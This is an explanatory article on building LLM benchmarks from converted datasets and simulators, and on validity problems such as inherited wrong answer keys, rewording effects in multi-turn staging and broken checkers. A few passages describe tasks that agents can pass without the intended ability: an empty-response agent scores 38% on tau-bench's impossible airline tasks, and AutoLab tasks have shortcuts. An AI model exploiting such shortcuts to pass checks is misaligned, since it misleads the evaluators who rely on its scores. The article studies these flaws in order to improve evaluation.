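# Converted datasets and simulated environments as sources of LLM benchmarks: construction, validity risks and verification

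## What a benchmark score claims, and where test items come from

A benchmark is a standardised test for a computer system. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots and software agents, and AI companies use the scores to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. A benchmark may need thousands of questions, and two methods greatly reduce the work of writing them. Builders can convert an existing question set into a new format, or they can program a simulated environment, such as an airline's booking desk, that generates tasks and their answers. Each method can introduce its own errors, and readers can't detect them from the final score alone.

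GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, has all the usual parts of a benchmark. An *item* is one problem, with whatever a grader needs to score it. The *answer key* holds the number that counts as correct. The scoring rule is exact match, so the score is the share of items where the model's final answer equals the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The word problems stand in for that reasoning because nobody can observe it directly.

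### From a score to an ability

People who rely on such a score rarely care about word problems. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can, for example, file taxes or teach children (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Mathematical ability can't be observed directly, and psychologists face the same difficulty with personality traits. They call an unobservable trait or ability a construct, and since the 1950s they have used the term *construct validity* for how far a test score supports claims about it.

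A benchmark's construct validity can vary widely depending on the claim its score is used to support. Solving a GSM8K problem takes reading comprehension and correct arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses points. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but say that using it to measure logical reasoning more broadly needs further justification.

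Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this into a general account, in which validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score and not to the test alone. A measurement supports a conclusion only together with extra assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them. What a benchmark directly yields is an average error over its $n$ items:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

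Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ the question, $y_i$ the answer key and $\ell$ the scoring rule. With exact match, $\ell$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the error is one minus the score.

The most modest inference from a benchmark score is to the model's average error on new items of the same kind. This inference is supported if there are enough items and they are independent of the model and drawn independently from a single distribution. Contamination, meaning that the model was exposed to the items or close variants of them before or during the test, breaks the items' independence from the model. A broader inference, to performance on other benchmarks for the same ability, needs evidence that performance holds up when the questions and scoring change. The broadest inference, to the ability itself, rests largely on argument about whether the items capture what is essential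 to the ability and cover its range, and whether the scoring rule rewards the right thing.

Even the modest inference can be surprisingly inaccurate. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Models scored 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the data. If a faithful copy can change scores that much, a deliberate change of format could well change them more. Claims about which model is better will therefore usually be safer than claims about how good either one is.

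### Two links for tasks in an environment

The path from ability to score gets longer when the test is a job instead of a question. An agent, an LLM that acts through tools over many steps, may have to rebook a flight or repair a program. A *checker*, which is a program or another model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, who audited ten such benchmarks, split the path into two links:

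agent has the ability ⇔ agent solves the task ⇔ checker reports success

The left-hand link is *task validity*, which holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. The right-hand link is *outcome validity*, which holds when the scoring procedure reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Each condition can fail in two ways. A task may be solvable by agents that lack the ability or unsolvable by agents that have it, and a scoring procedure may accept a failed attempt or reject a correct solution.

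τ-bench, which places an agent in the role of a customer-service worker, contains a failure of task validity. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose. A customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, for example, and the agent should recognise that the rules forbid it. The benchmark defines success on these tasks as leaving the environment unchanged. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without looking up a single ticket rule. The border between the two conditions is blurry here. Zhu and colleagues present the case as a failure of task validity, but their checklist files the same flaw under outcome validity, on the ground that an unchanged database is too trivial an end state to check for.

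The clearest case of poor outcome validity comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model writes a code change, and hidden tests check whether it works. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes the tests and fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, at least 59.4% of which had serious flaws in the tests or the description. That rate doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because the auditors picked ones that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Still, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's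 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the successor, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

Those checkers are ordinary programs, which can return the same verdict on the same work every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a fixed rule must also be the right rule, and that a score of 82% does not establish that an agent has 82% of the intended capability. A task can also be faulty even when current agents solve it as intended. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes tasks in a collection called AutoLab that had a *shortcut*, a way to score without the intended ability, although several agents solved them properly. The paper still counts the shortcut as a defect because another agent, or the same agent on another run, may take it.

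A benchmark's tasks and scoring can be sound while a broader claim based on its score is false. If every airline task were sound and the checker never erred, the score would still only measure how well a model handles airline bookings. Anyone who calls it a measure of customer service has to argue for that separately.

### Four routes to an item

Test items reach a benchmark by four routes, which differ most in what makes the answer key correct.

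| Route | Where the item comes from | What the answer key rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | A person writes it for the benchmark | The writer's own solution, and whoever checks it |
| Conversion | An existing question set, the *source dataset* | The source's key, provided it survives the change |
| Simulation | A program that maintains an artificial world and its rules | The recorded state of that world |
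| Free generation | A language model writes it in response to a prompt | The model's own answer, until someone checks it |

GSM8K took the first route. Its builders gave annotators varied starting prompts, and other people tested the results for reliability before release. Free generation is the fastest route, but its answers have the weakest support because they come from neither an existing answer key nor a world state.

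A *converted benchmark* changes the format, context or setting of items from a source dataset. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a largely converted benchmark that tests how agents handle long histories. It takes datasets meant for models that read a long text in one go, cuts the text into chunks and feeds them to an agent one after another, as if they were turns in a conversation. One source, BANKING77, contains bank customers' messages, each labelled with one of 77 intents. In the converted version, the agent sees labelled messages in its history and then has to label new ones, and the score is meant to measure "test-time learning", the capacity to pick up a skill during use. Although the items hardly changed, any evidence that BANKING77 is a good test of sorting messages doesn't automatically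 support this new claim.

A *simulator-generated benchmark* gets its tasks and answers from a program that maintains an artificial world. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAME-Bench, which has the basic elements of this design. The builders first fix a closed set of entities, such as the hotels and restaurants available to a trip planner. A planning stage then produces a storyboard of symbolic operations within that world, and a language model turns the storyboard into a long conversation between a traveller and an assistant. A question might ask for the price of the hotel on day 1, when the conversation also gives a price for day 2. The plan records which price belongs to which day, so the builders can derive the answer key automatically.

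Some benchmarks combine these routes. CAME-Bench has a symbolic plan, but a language model writes the text. If the model drops or garbles a detail, the answer key will still match the plan but not the text that the tested system reads, so Yang and colleagues add human verification. MemoryAgentBench also combines routes. For one part, Hu and colleagues ran an automated pipeline over novels to produce new questions about the order of events. For another, they took pairs of statements from an older dataset, each a true fact and a rewritten version that contradicts it, and placed the rewritten version later in the history. The agent has to go by the later statement, so the answer key counts a falsehood as correct. This is fine as long as readers remember that the part tests updating rather than knowledge. Other builders keep the routes separate within a single benchmark. *AMA-Bench* (2026) has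 one subset from real agent activity and a synthetic one that its builders can extend to any length.

Some benchmarks fit none of the four neatly. SWE-bench Verified reuses bug reports that programmers didn't write as test questions. It still has the main feature of conversion, which is that people made the material for another purpose.

### How common each source is

The best available count comes from a November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then read those and kept 445. The team checked the automatic screening by hand on 50 papers and found that it had wrongly discarded one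 of the nine that belonged.

Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, which gives some idea of how much the judgements depend on who made them. The measure is the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean over 30 questions was .524, which the review calls moderate.

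On the source of items, 43.3% of the benchmarks used newly handcrafted ones, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% used items that an LLM had generated. These figures add up to 155.3%, because most benchmarks combine sources: only 33.6% relied on a single one, and 7.7% took their items solely from another benchmark. So the 42.6% is a count of benchmarks with some reused data in them, and pure conversions are much rarer. (The review's recommendations attach the 38.2% to "previous benchmarks or human exams" together, which can't be right if existing benchmarks alone account for 42.6%. The version in the results section is the one to use.)

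Agreement on this question was .561, though by a lenient standard. Reviewers could tick several sources, and the review counted two answers as agreeing if the number of sources both reviewers ticked, divided by the number ticked by at least one of them, exceeded 0.3. For example, if one reviewer ticked "existing benchmark" and "LLM-generated" and the other ticked "existing benchmark" and "handcrafted", they shared one source out of three and counted as agreeing. The percentages are reliable enough to show that reuse is about as common as handcrafting, but not to show which is more common.

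Simulation is harder to count because the review has no category for it. The nearest is "constructed tasks", which 40.7% of the benchmarks used and 28.5% used exclusively. This label depends on how little a task resembles real use of a model, regardless of how the task was produced. It therefore includes tasks that need no simulator, such as the review's example of a test in which the model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what each speaker believes. It also excludes some simulations. The review classifies shopping on a mock website, with requests collected from real people, as a *partially real-world* task. Reviewers also often disagreed about how to classify tasks, giving matching answers for only 31.7% of the double-coded papers (kappa = .146). The 40.7% figure suggests that artificial tasks are common, but it doesn't measure the share of benchmarks that are simulated.

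These numbers cover academic papers up to 2024. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it predates the agent benchmarks of the last two years.

Only 53.4% of the reviewed papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what its builders intended, so anyone who wants to rely on a score often has to examine the items and their origins directly. For both converted and simulated items, this means asking how the builders control quality and what their checks would miss. It also means asking whether an outsider can trace each item back to the question, record or line of code it came from, and which biases were introduced by the people who made the source dataset or wrote the simulator's rules.

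## How an existing question set is converted into a new test

A converted item usually keeps the answer key of its source. This saves work, but a correct key can become wrong when the item changes. Builders convert items in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Conversion | What goes in | What comes out | How the key can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer format | A question with its answer or a list of options | A yes-or-no judgement about two sentences, or an open question | The new format makes other answers correct |
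| Reassembled material | Separate documents or chat histories | One long history that arrives in pieces | An added text supports a different answer |
| Edited facts | True statements and altered versions of them | A history in which later statements override earlier ones | An edit for one question changes the answer to another |
| Staging | A complete written task | A conversation in which a simulated user supplies the details bit by bit | The rewriting drops or alters a detail |

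### Changing the answer format

Language-processing researchers were already changing answer formats in the 2000s to make entailment tests, in which a model judges whether one text implies another. To convert a question-answering item, a builder keeps the passage as the first text and combines the question and answer into a statement, which becomes the second. For example, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "George Eliot" become "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*". Some of the pairs in the 2005 PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment challenge were built from question-answering material. In 2018, GLUE, a collection of language tests, used a simpler method to convert SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question was paired with single sentences from its paragraph, and the model had to judge whether the sentence contained the answer.

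A yes-or-no label is easier to score than free text, but the new item is also easier to answer, because the model no longer has to find the answer or put it into words. If the two labels are equally common, guessing scores 50%. Builders also need to recheck the labels, because copying "correct" from the source as "entailed" can introduce errors. For example, if the passage describes *Middlemarch* as a novel of 1871 and never names its author, "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" is true but not entailed.

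To convert multiple choice into free response, the builder deletes the options and keeps the text of the correct one as the key. "Which of these is a noble gas?" has one correct answer if the options are oxygen, neon, nitrogen and chlorine. Without the options, argon and helium are also correct, but the key still lists only neon. The builder has to drop such questions or add the other correct answers to their keys. The builder also needs a checker that accepts "Ne" and "it's neon", rather than one that only matches the letter B. In return, a model can no longer score about 25% by choosing at random among four options.

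Changing the format of a question can also make the score a better measure of the intended ability. MemoryAgentBench, a memory benchmark converted largely from existing datasets, takes part of its material from five datasets of short texts with category labels. Hu and colleagues numbered the categories, and the agent has to answer with the number. A model with good English could often guess that a message about a missing bank card belongs under a label like "lost card". It can't guess the category's number, so it has to work out the numbering from the labelled examples in its history, as a test of learning during use should require.

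### Reassembling the material

Reassembly puts existing texts into a new context without changing the texts themselves. For one question set in MemoryAgentBench, Hu and colleagues took 100 questions that originally came with fairly short contexts. They pooled the documents, removed duplicates, shuffled the rest and joined them into a single text of about 197,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), keeping the passages that contained the answers. The agent receives this text in chunks, each with a request to memorise it, and gets the questions only after the last chunk.

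Hu and colleagues rebuilt LongMemEval, a 500-question test of how well chat assistants remember long histories, in a similar way. They arranged conversation segments by date, joined them into five dialogues of about 355,000 tokens each and attached 300 questions to them. An agent would normally have to rebuild its memory for each question, which is slow. Mem0, one of the systems in the study, took 2,946 seconds to build its memory for this part of the benchmark, and 18,483 seconds when the chunks were smaller.

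Each dialogue has 60 questions on average, so an agent that garbles one dialogue can get dozens of questions wrong at once. A margin of error calculated as if the 300 questions were independent will therefore be too narrow. Joining histories can also give a question two answers. If one segment mentions the user's dog Max and another mentions the user's dog Bella, "What is my dog's name?" becomes ambiguous once both segments belong to the same person. The builder has to look for such conflicts in the joined history, because neither source item was faulty on its own.

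Chunk size can change which system scores higher. Hu and colleagues tested several chunk sizes on the 197,000-token document questions. With 512-token chunks, HippoRAG-v2, which organises text into a graph, scored 76% and BM25, an old keyword-search method, scored 66%. With 4,096-token chunks, HippoRAG-v2 fell to 49% and BM25 stayed at 66%. The source dataset had no chunks, so it can't be used to determine the right size. To limit cost, the main comparison uses 4,096-token chunks on every task for four of the slower systems, while most others get 512-token chunks on several tasks. Some of the gap between those four systems and the rest may therefore come from the conversion.

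### Editing facts

MemoryAgentBench's test of updating uses contradictory pairs of statements from MQuAKE, a dataset for studying edits to a model's stored knowledge. Hu and colleagues numbered the statements, gave the false one in each pair the higher number, and joined the statements from many pairs into one long text in numerical order. Some questions need a single fact, such as the country where a tool originated, while others need a chain of facts, such as the place where a person's spouse died.

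The order of the facts alone wouldn't make the answer key correct, because an agent could reasonably prefer the true statement. So the prompt states that newer facts have larger serial numbers, and it tells the agent to use the newest fact when facts conflict, answer from the supplied facts and ignore the real world. These instructions make the answer definite, but they also make the task less like ordinary memory, where facts aren't numbered. An agent could do well by following the numbering rule without any general sense of which information is out of date.

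Scores on the full-length version were so low that Hu and colleagues checked whether the questions were solvable. They gave a 6,000-token version to OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered 100% of the single-fact questions and 80% of the chained ones correctly. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 61% and 14%. They conclude that the questions are sound and that the agents fail because of the length. This is convincing for single facts, but o4-mini missed a fifth of the chained questions even in the short version, and a longer text contains more edits as well as more words. An edit made for one question may change a link in another question's chain, and the inherited answer key would then be wrong only in the long version. A program that follows every chain through the finished list of facts could find such cases.

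### Staging a task as a conversation

Staging changes an item more than the other conversions do, and it has the best-documented procedure. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) studied what happens when a user gives a task piecemeal, as people often do with chatbots. They took about 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and broke each into *shards*, short messages that each carry one detail. The six kinds of task were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents. Each task kept the scoring method of its source benchmark.

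In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the solver must work out how long it takes him to have 60. Since 8 snowballs melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour, and the answer is $60/12 = 5$ hours.

GPT-4o first marks the segments of the original text that each carry one piece of information, and tasks with fewer than three segments are discarded. The model then rephrases each segment as a message, or shard, that makes sense by itself, and puts the overall goal first. Jay's problem becomes five shards. The first is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four give the remaining details, which are that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

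The rewriting could drop the sister without changing the answer, but dropping the target of 60 would make the problem unsolvable. Dropping the melting clue would be worse in a way, because the problem would still look complete. Its correct answer would now be $60/20 = 3$ hours, but the inherited key would still list 5, so the checker would mark a model's correct answer wrong.

An automatic filter exists to catch such losses. A model attempts each task ten times in the original wording, ten times with all the shards joined up in one bulleted list, and ten times with that list shuffled below the opening shard. The shuffled version tests whether the shards depend on their order. A task survives if

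$$\bar{P}_{\text{joined}} \ge 0.8\,\bar{P}_{\text{original}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{P}_{\text{shuffled}} \ge 0.8\,\bar{P}_{\text{original}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average score over the ten runs. A model that always solves Jay's problem in the original wording must solve it at least 8 times out of 10 in each reworded version. With the melting clue gone it would keep answering 3, score close to zero and fail the test.

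The filter cannot catch faults that were already in the source. Suppose two snowballs melt at once at the end of each quarter of an hour. Jay then makes 5 and loses 2 per quarter, so after 19 quarters, or 4.75 hours, he has 57. He needs 9 more minutes to make the last three, so he reaches 60 after 4.9 hours. A model that reads the problem this way disagrees with the key in all three versions, so its scores match and the item passes the filter.

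Finally, two of the researchers reviewed every task by hand. They could edit, add or remove shards, or reject the task. The review took one to three minutes per task, and preparing 100 tasks took about three hours of manual work. In the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that the reviewers merged, split and reordered shards to make them resemble things a user might say.

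### Which tasks survive the filter

Filtering by a model's success also affects which tasks enter the benchmark. Suppose a rewording is harmless, so the model has the same chance of success with the original and the joined-up list. If that chance is 95% and the runs are independent, the task will fail the 0.8 test by chance about 1% of the time. If it is 50%, the task will fail about 28% of the time, and the shuffled list gives it another chance to fail. The filter therefore tends to remove sound conversions of tasks that the model finds hard but not impossible. Tasks that the model never solves always pass, since 0.8 times zero is zero, so only the human reviewers can reject a broken one.

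Laban and colleagues also left out the easiest database queries because these tended to yield too few shards. They kept 45 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, one of their sources, and discarded the rest as too simple to divide. The converted set therefore favours tasks that have many separate requirements but that a model can solve fairly consistently when given them all in a single message. They don't measure how much this selection affects their results. Scores on the remaining tasks aren't comparable with published scores on the whole source dataset, even when the tasks keep their original wording.

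### Separating rewording from staging

Once a task has its shards, GPT-4o-mini plays the user in an automated conversation. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rephrases it lightly. Other calls to GPT-4o-mini check whether the tested model's reply is an attempt at an answer, and extract that answer for scoring. The conversation ends when the model gets the task right or the shards run out. Laban and colleagues explain that the conversation's score is that of its best answer. This favours the staged version, because a model may get several attempts, while the single-message versions allow only one.

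Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, Laban and colleagues still found that scores fell by an average of 39% from the original tasks to the staged ones. This is a relative figure, so a drop from 90 to 55 counts as 39%.

Staging both rewords the text and splits it across messages. The joined-up list is the control, because it has the new wording but arrives in one message. Models' scores on it were 95.1% of their scores on the original, so rewording can explain only a small part of the average fall. This figure is somewhat higher than it would be for an unselected set of conversions, because the filter removed the tasks on which joining up did visible harm. That doesn't undermine the comparison with the staged version, which uses the same surviving tasks.

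The average does hide some large exceptions, as a few of the scores show.

| Model and task | Original | Joined-up | Staged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 91.7 | 91.8 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool calls | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o, table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Python functions | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |

On maths, Llama's score falls only when the shards arrive one by one. On Python functions it falls by 20.4 points, but 19.3 of those are already lost in the joined-up version, so nearly all of the loss comes with the rewording. Someone who saw only the original and staged scores would wrongly attribute that loss to the staged conversation. A benchmark with several kinds of task needs the joined-up control for each kind.

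*SCB* (2026), a later conversion into speech, tests voice models on the same three versions and shows that the control can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the original tasks, 81.6% on the joined-up version and 76.6% on the staged one. The new wording had made the tasks easier, and staging them then lowered the model's score by 5 points. Comparing only the original and staged scores would have suggested that conversation helps. A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with native audio scored 85.0%, 80.0% and 55.0% on the same three versions, in that order. It led GPT-4o Realtime by 15 points on the original tasks but trailed it by more than 20 on the staged ones.

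### What goes wrong in the staged version

Laban and colleagues also asked whether models lose the ability to do these tasks or only the ability to do them consistently. Each model attempted each task ten times per version. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

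Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the original to the staged version, while unreliability rose by 112%. So a model that fails a staged task will often solve it on another run. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum helped little. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had an unreliability of about 30 points, because one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

Their explanation is that models answer too soon, filling in missing details with guesses and keeping those guesses when the real details arrive. In the maths and programming conversations, models averaged 30.9 when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that invite early answers may differ from the others. In an experiment that gives stronger evidence, the simulated user restated all the details in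 one message at the end of the staged conversation. GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored on the joined-up version. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the earlier turns probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

The size of the fall also depends on the task. When Laban and colleagues tested translation by revealing two more sentences of a German text at each turn, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse. A model can finish translating each pair of sentences before it sees the next, whereas the detail that Jay's snowballs melt changes the answer to the whole problem. The 39% fall therefore applies to tasks in which a late detail can overturn earlier work, not to conversation in general.

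Errors by the simulated user could have produced some of the fall. To check, the researchers read simulated conversations (the paper gives their number as 100 in one place and 200 in another) for the four kinds of task that use a language model as the user. The user revealed exactly one shard in 96.0% of the turns. The program classified 95.2% of the replies correctly and extracted 97.0% of the answers properly. Many errors did no harm because a later turn corrected them, and the researchers judged 97.8% of the conversations valid overall, and 96.0% for maths and programming. Mistakes on this scale can't account for a fall of 39%, although the check only covers whether the simulator worked as intended, not how closely it resembles a real user.

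### Is one detail per turn too artificial?

People rarely spread a maths problem over five messages, and Laban and colleagues concede that the format can seem unrealistic and adversarial. To test whether this matters, they took 31 tasks with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards into sets of seven, six and so on down to two, keeping the underlying problems the same. The two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, became much less reliable as soon as there were two shards, and spreading the details over more turns made little further difference.

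That is a good answer to the complaint about the number of messages. It rests on two models and on unusually detailed tasks, but if the format hurt only because it was extremely fragmented, it should have become much easier with two shards. It doesn't address the separate complaint about how the simulated user reacts to mistakes.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make that complaint in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. Their simulated users, like those of Laban and colleagues, don't object when the model makes a false assumption but simply give the next detail, which the model may treat as approval. Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is a sensible strategy for a system trained to be helpful, and that the fall in performance reflects a misunderstanding between user and model more than a lack of ability. They added a mediator, a second model that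 rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request for the tested model. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score on staged tasks rose from 48.5% to 72.6%.

This fits the evidence that models do better when someone gathers the details for them. It gives weaker support to the claim that the staged conversations leave out information a model needs, because the user has normally revealed every shard by the last turn. Liu and colleagues report no joined-up control, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from wording. They reordered the shards because, they say, the original study revealed them at random, but the conference version by Laban and colleagues describes a user who picks the shard that best fits the conversation.

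### Newer models

The 15 models in the original study date from early 2025 or before, but later models still have the problem. Liu and colleagues reran four of the six kinds of task, and GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% on the original tasks to 48.5% on the staged ones. (The paper reports 92.7% for the original tasks, but the four task scores average 91.05%.) DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

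Laban's own team found a milder effect. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop across all six kinds of task shrank from 39% to 33% with models from GPT-5 onward, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its score on Python tasks and DeepSeek lost a fifth. These results don't contradict each other, because the reruns used different models and Liu and colleagues changed the order of the shards, but they make any single figure for "newer models" doubtful.

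Training can remove much of the fall. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used the sharding recipe to turn GSM8K problems that weren't in the test into training material. Before training, their five small open models showed falls of at least 31% on staged maths. The researchers first trained each model to hold back or ask for missing details, then trained it to match its answers at the end of a staged conversation to those it gave to the joined-up list. This closed between 75% and 100% of the gap.

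The result supports the view that the models had the mathematical ability all along. It also complicates the use of staged tasks as a benchmark, because the training and test conversations came from the same conversion procedure. A trained model has therefore practiced with details that arrive one at a time and with a user who eventually supplies all of them. Extending the improvement to database queries and tool calls took a little more training. A high staged score from a trained model is good evidence that it can handle this kind of conversation, but weaker evidence that it can handle users who change their minds or never supply a necessary detail.

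## What a converted benchmark inherits from its source

Even a careful conversion can produce a poor test if the source dataset has wrong answers, is already in the models' training data, covers too little or rewards guessing. Builders tend to pick well-known datasets, which have had the most time to leak. Researchers have also studied these datasets the longest, so builders can look up many of their faults.

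### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

MMLU contains about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students helped gather from free online material. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts checked 100 random questions per subject. They judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In the virology sample, 57% were faulty.

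Anyone who converts MMLU today starts with some faults from an earlier conversion, in which MMLU's builders took many questions from textbooks and exams. In college chemistry, the software sometimes misread questions that ran over several lines, so part of the question became option A and option D disappeared. Other questions may have lost their correct answer when someone cut five options to four. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there.

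Gema and colleagues also report that errors change rankings, but they overstate their most striking example. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th to first on virology after the faulty questions are removed. The 16th place comes from a list of more than 50 models and the first place from a list of ten. Among those ten, the model rises from eighth to a four-way tie for first.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer key for one. In one removed problem, a farm has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next. The paper gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%,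 but 27 out of 300 is 9%. The higher figure is probably right, because Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, count 88 invalid questions out of 997 (8.8%) using annotations from the same cleaning project. The 9% is a minimum, since the method misses any faulty question on which all the models match the key.

The same cleaning project removed 66 of 250 questions from SQuAD2.0, which extends SQuAD with questions whose answers aren't in the passage. One removed question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had made by replacing "is" with "isn't" in a SQuAD question.

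More recent audits cover harder or more specialised tests. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), SQL experts reviewed two sets of database queries. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a human check of two sets in which models translate English into formal logic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI agent checked the answers to medical calculations. A human evaluation in *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 wrong answers in LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations.

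| Test | Checked | Faulty |
|---|---|---:|
| BIRD, database queries | Mini-Dev subset | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, database queries | 121 questions | 62.8% |
| FOLIO, formal logic | 275 questions | about 42.5% |
| MALLS, formal logic | 100 questions | about 42% |
| MedCalc, medical calculations | 1,047 questions | 26.6% (suspected) |
| LoCoMo, conversation memory | 314 questions | 6.1% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the auditors counted different things. The MedCalc figure is the least certain because human reviewers completed only seven reviews, although they agreed with the agent in all seven.

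Some answer keys remain in doubt even after an audit. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. It confirmed 668 items as correct and revised others, but left 689 marked as uncertain, with notes on the expertise needed to settle them.

### Following an error into a derived test

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, several of them derived from older datasets. They used the answers of 114 models and a statistical model from educational testing:

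$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that model $m$ matches the key on item $i$. It depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$, the item's difficulty $b_i$, and $a_i$, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The parameter $c_i$ is the rate at which very weak models match the key, and $d_i$ is the rate for arbitrarily strong ones. The researchers fitted each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged it if the second fit was better. In that case, models match the key less often as they get stronger, which suggests the key is wrong.

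This method flagged 874 items. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assessed other models' arguments for and against each answer key and classed 81% of the flagged items as either mislabelled or a matter of taste. A flag doesn't prove that a key is wrong, because strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand and traced several errors to their sources.

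GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, inherited a wrong answer from its source. In one question, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day, and the model must work out how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is $2 \times 4 \times 30 = 240$, but GSM8K's key is 150, apparently because its written solution gives one of the neighbours a single apple a day. GSM-MC copied 150 as the correct option and left out 240, so a model can no longer give the right answer, as it still could in GSM8K.

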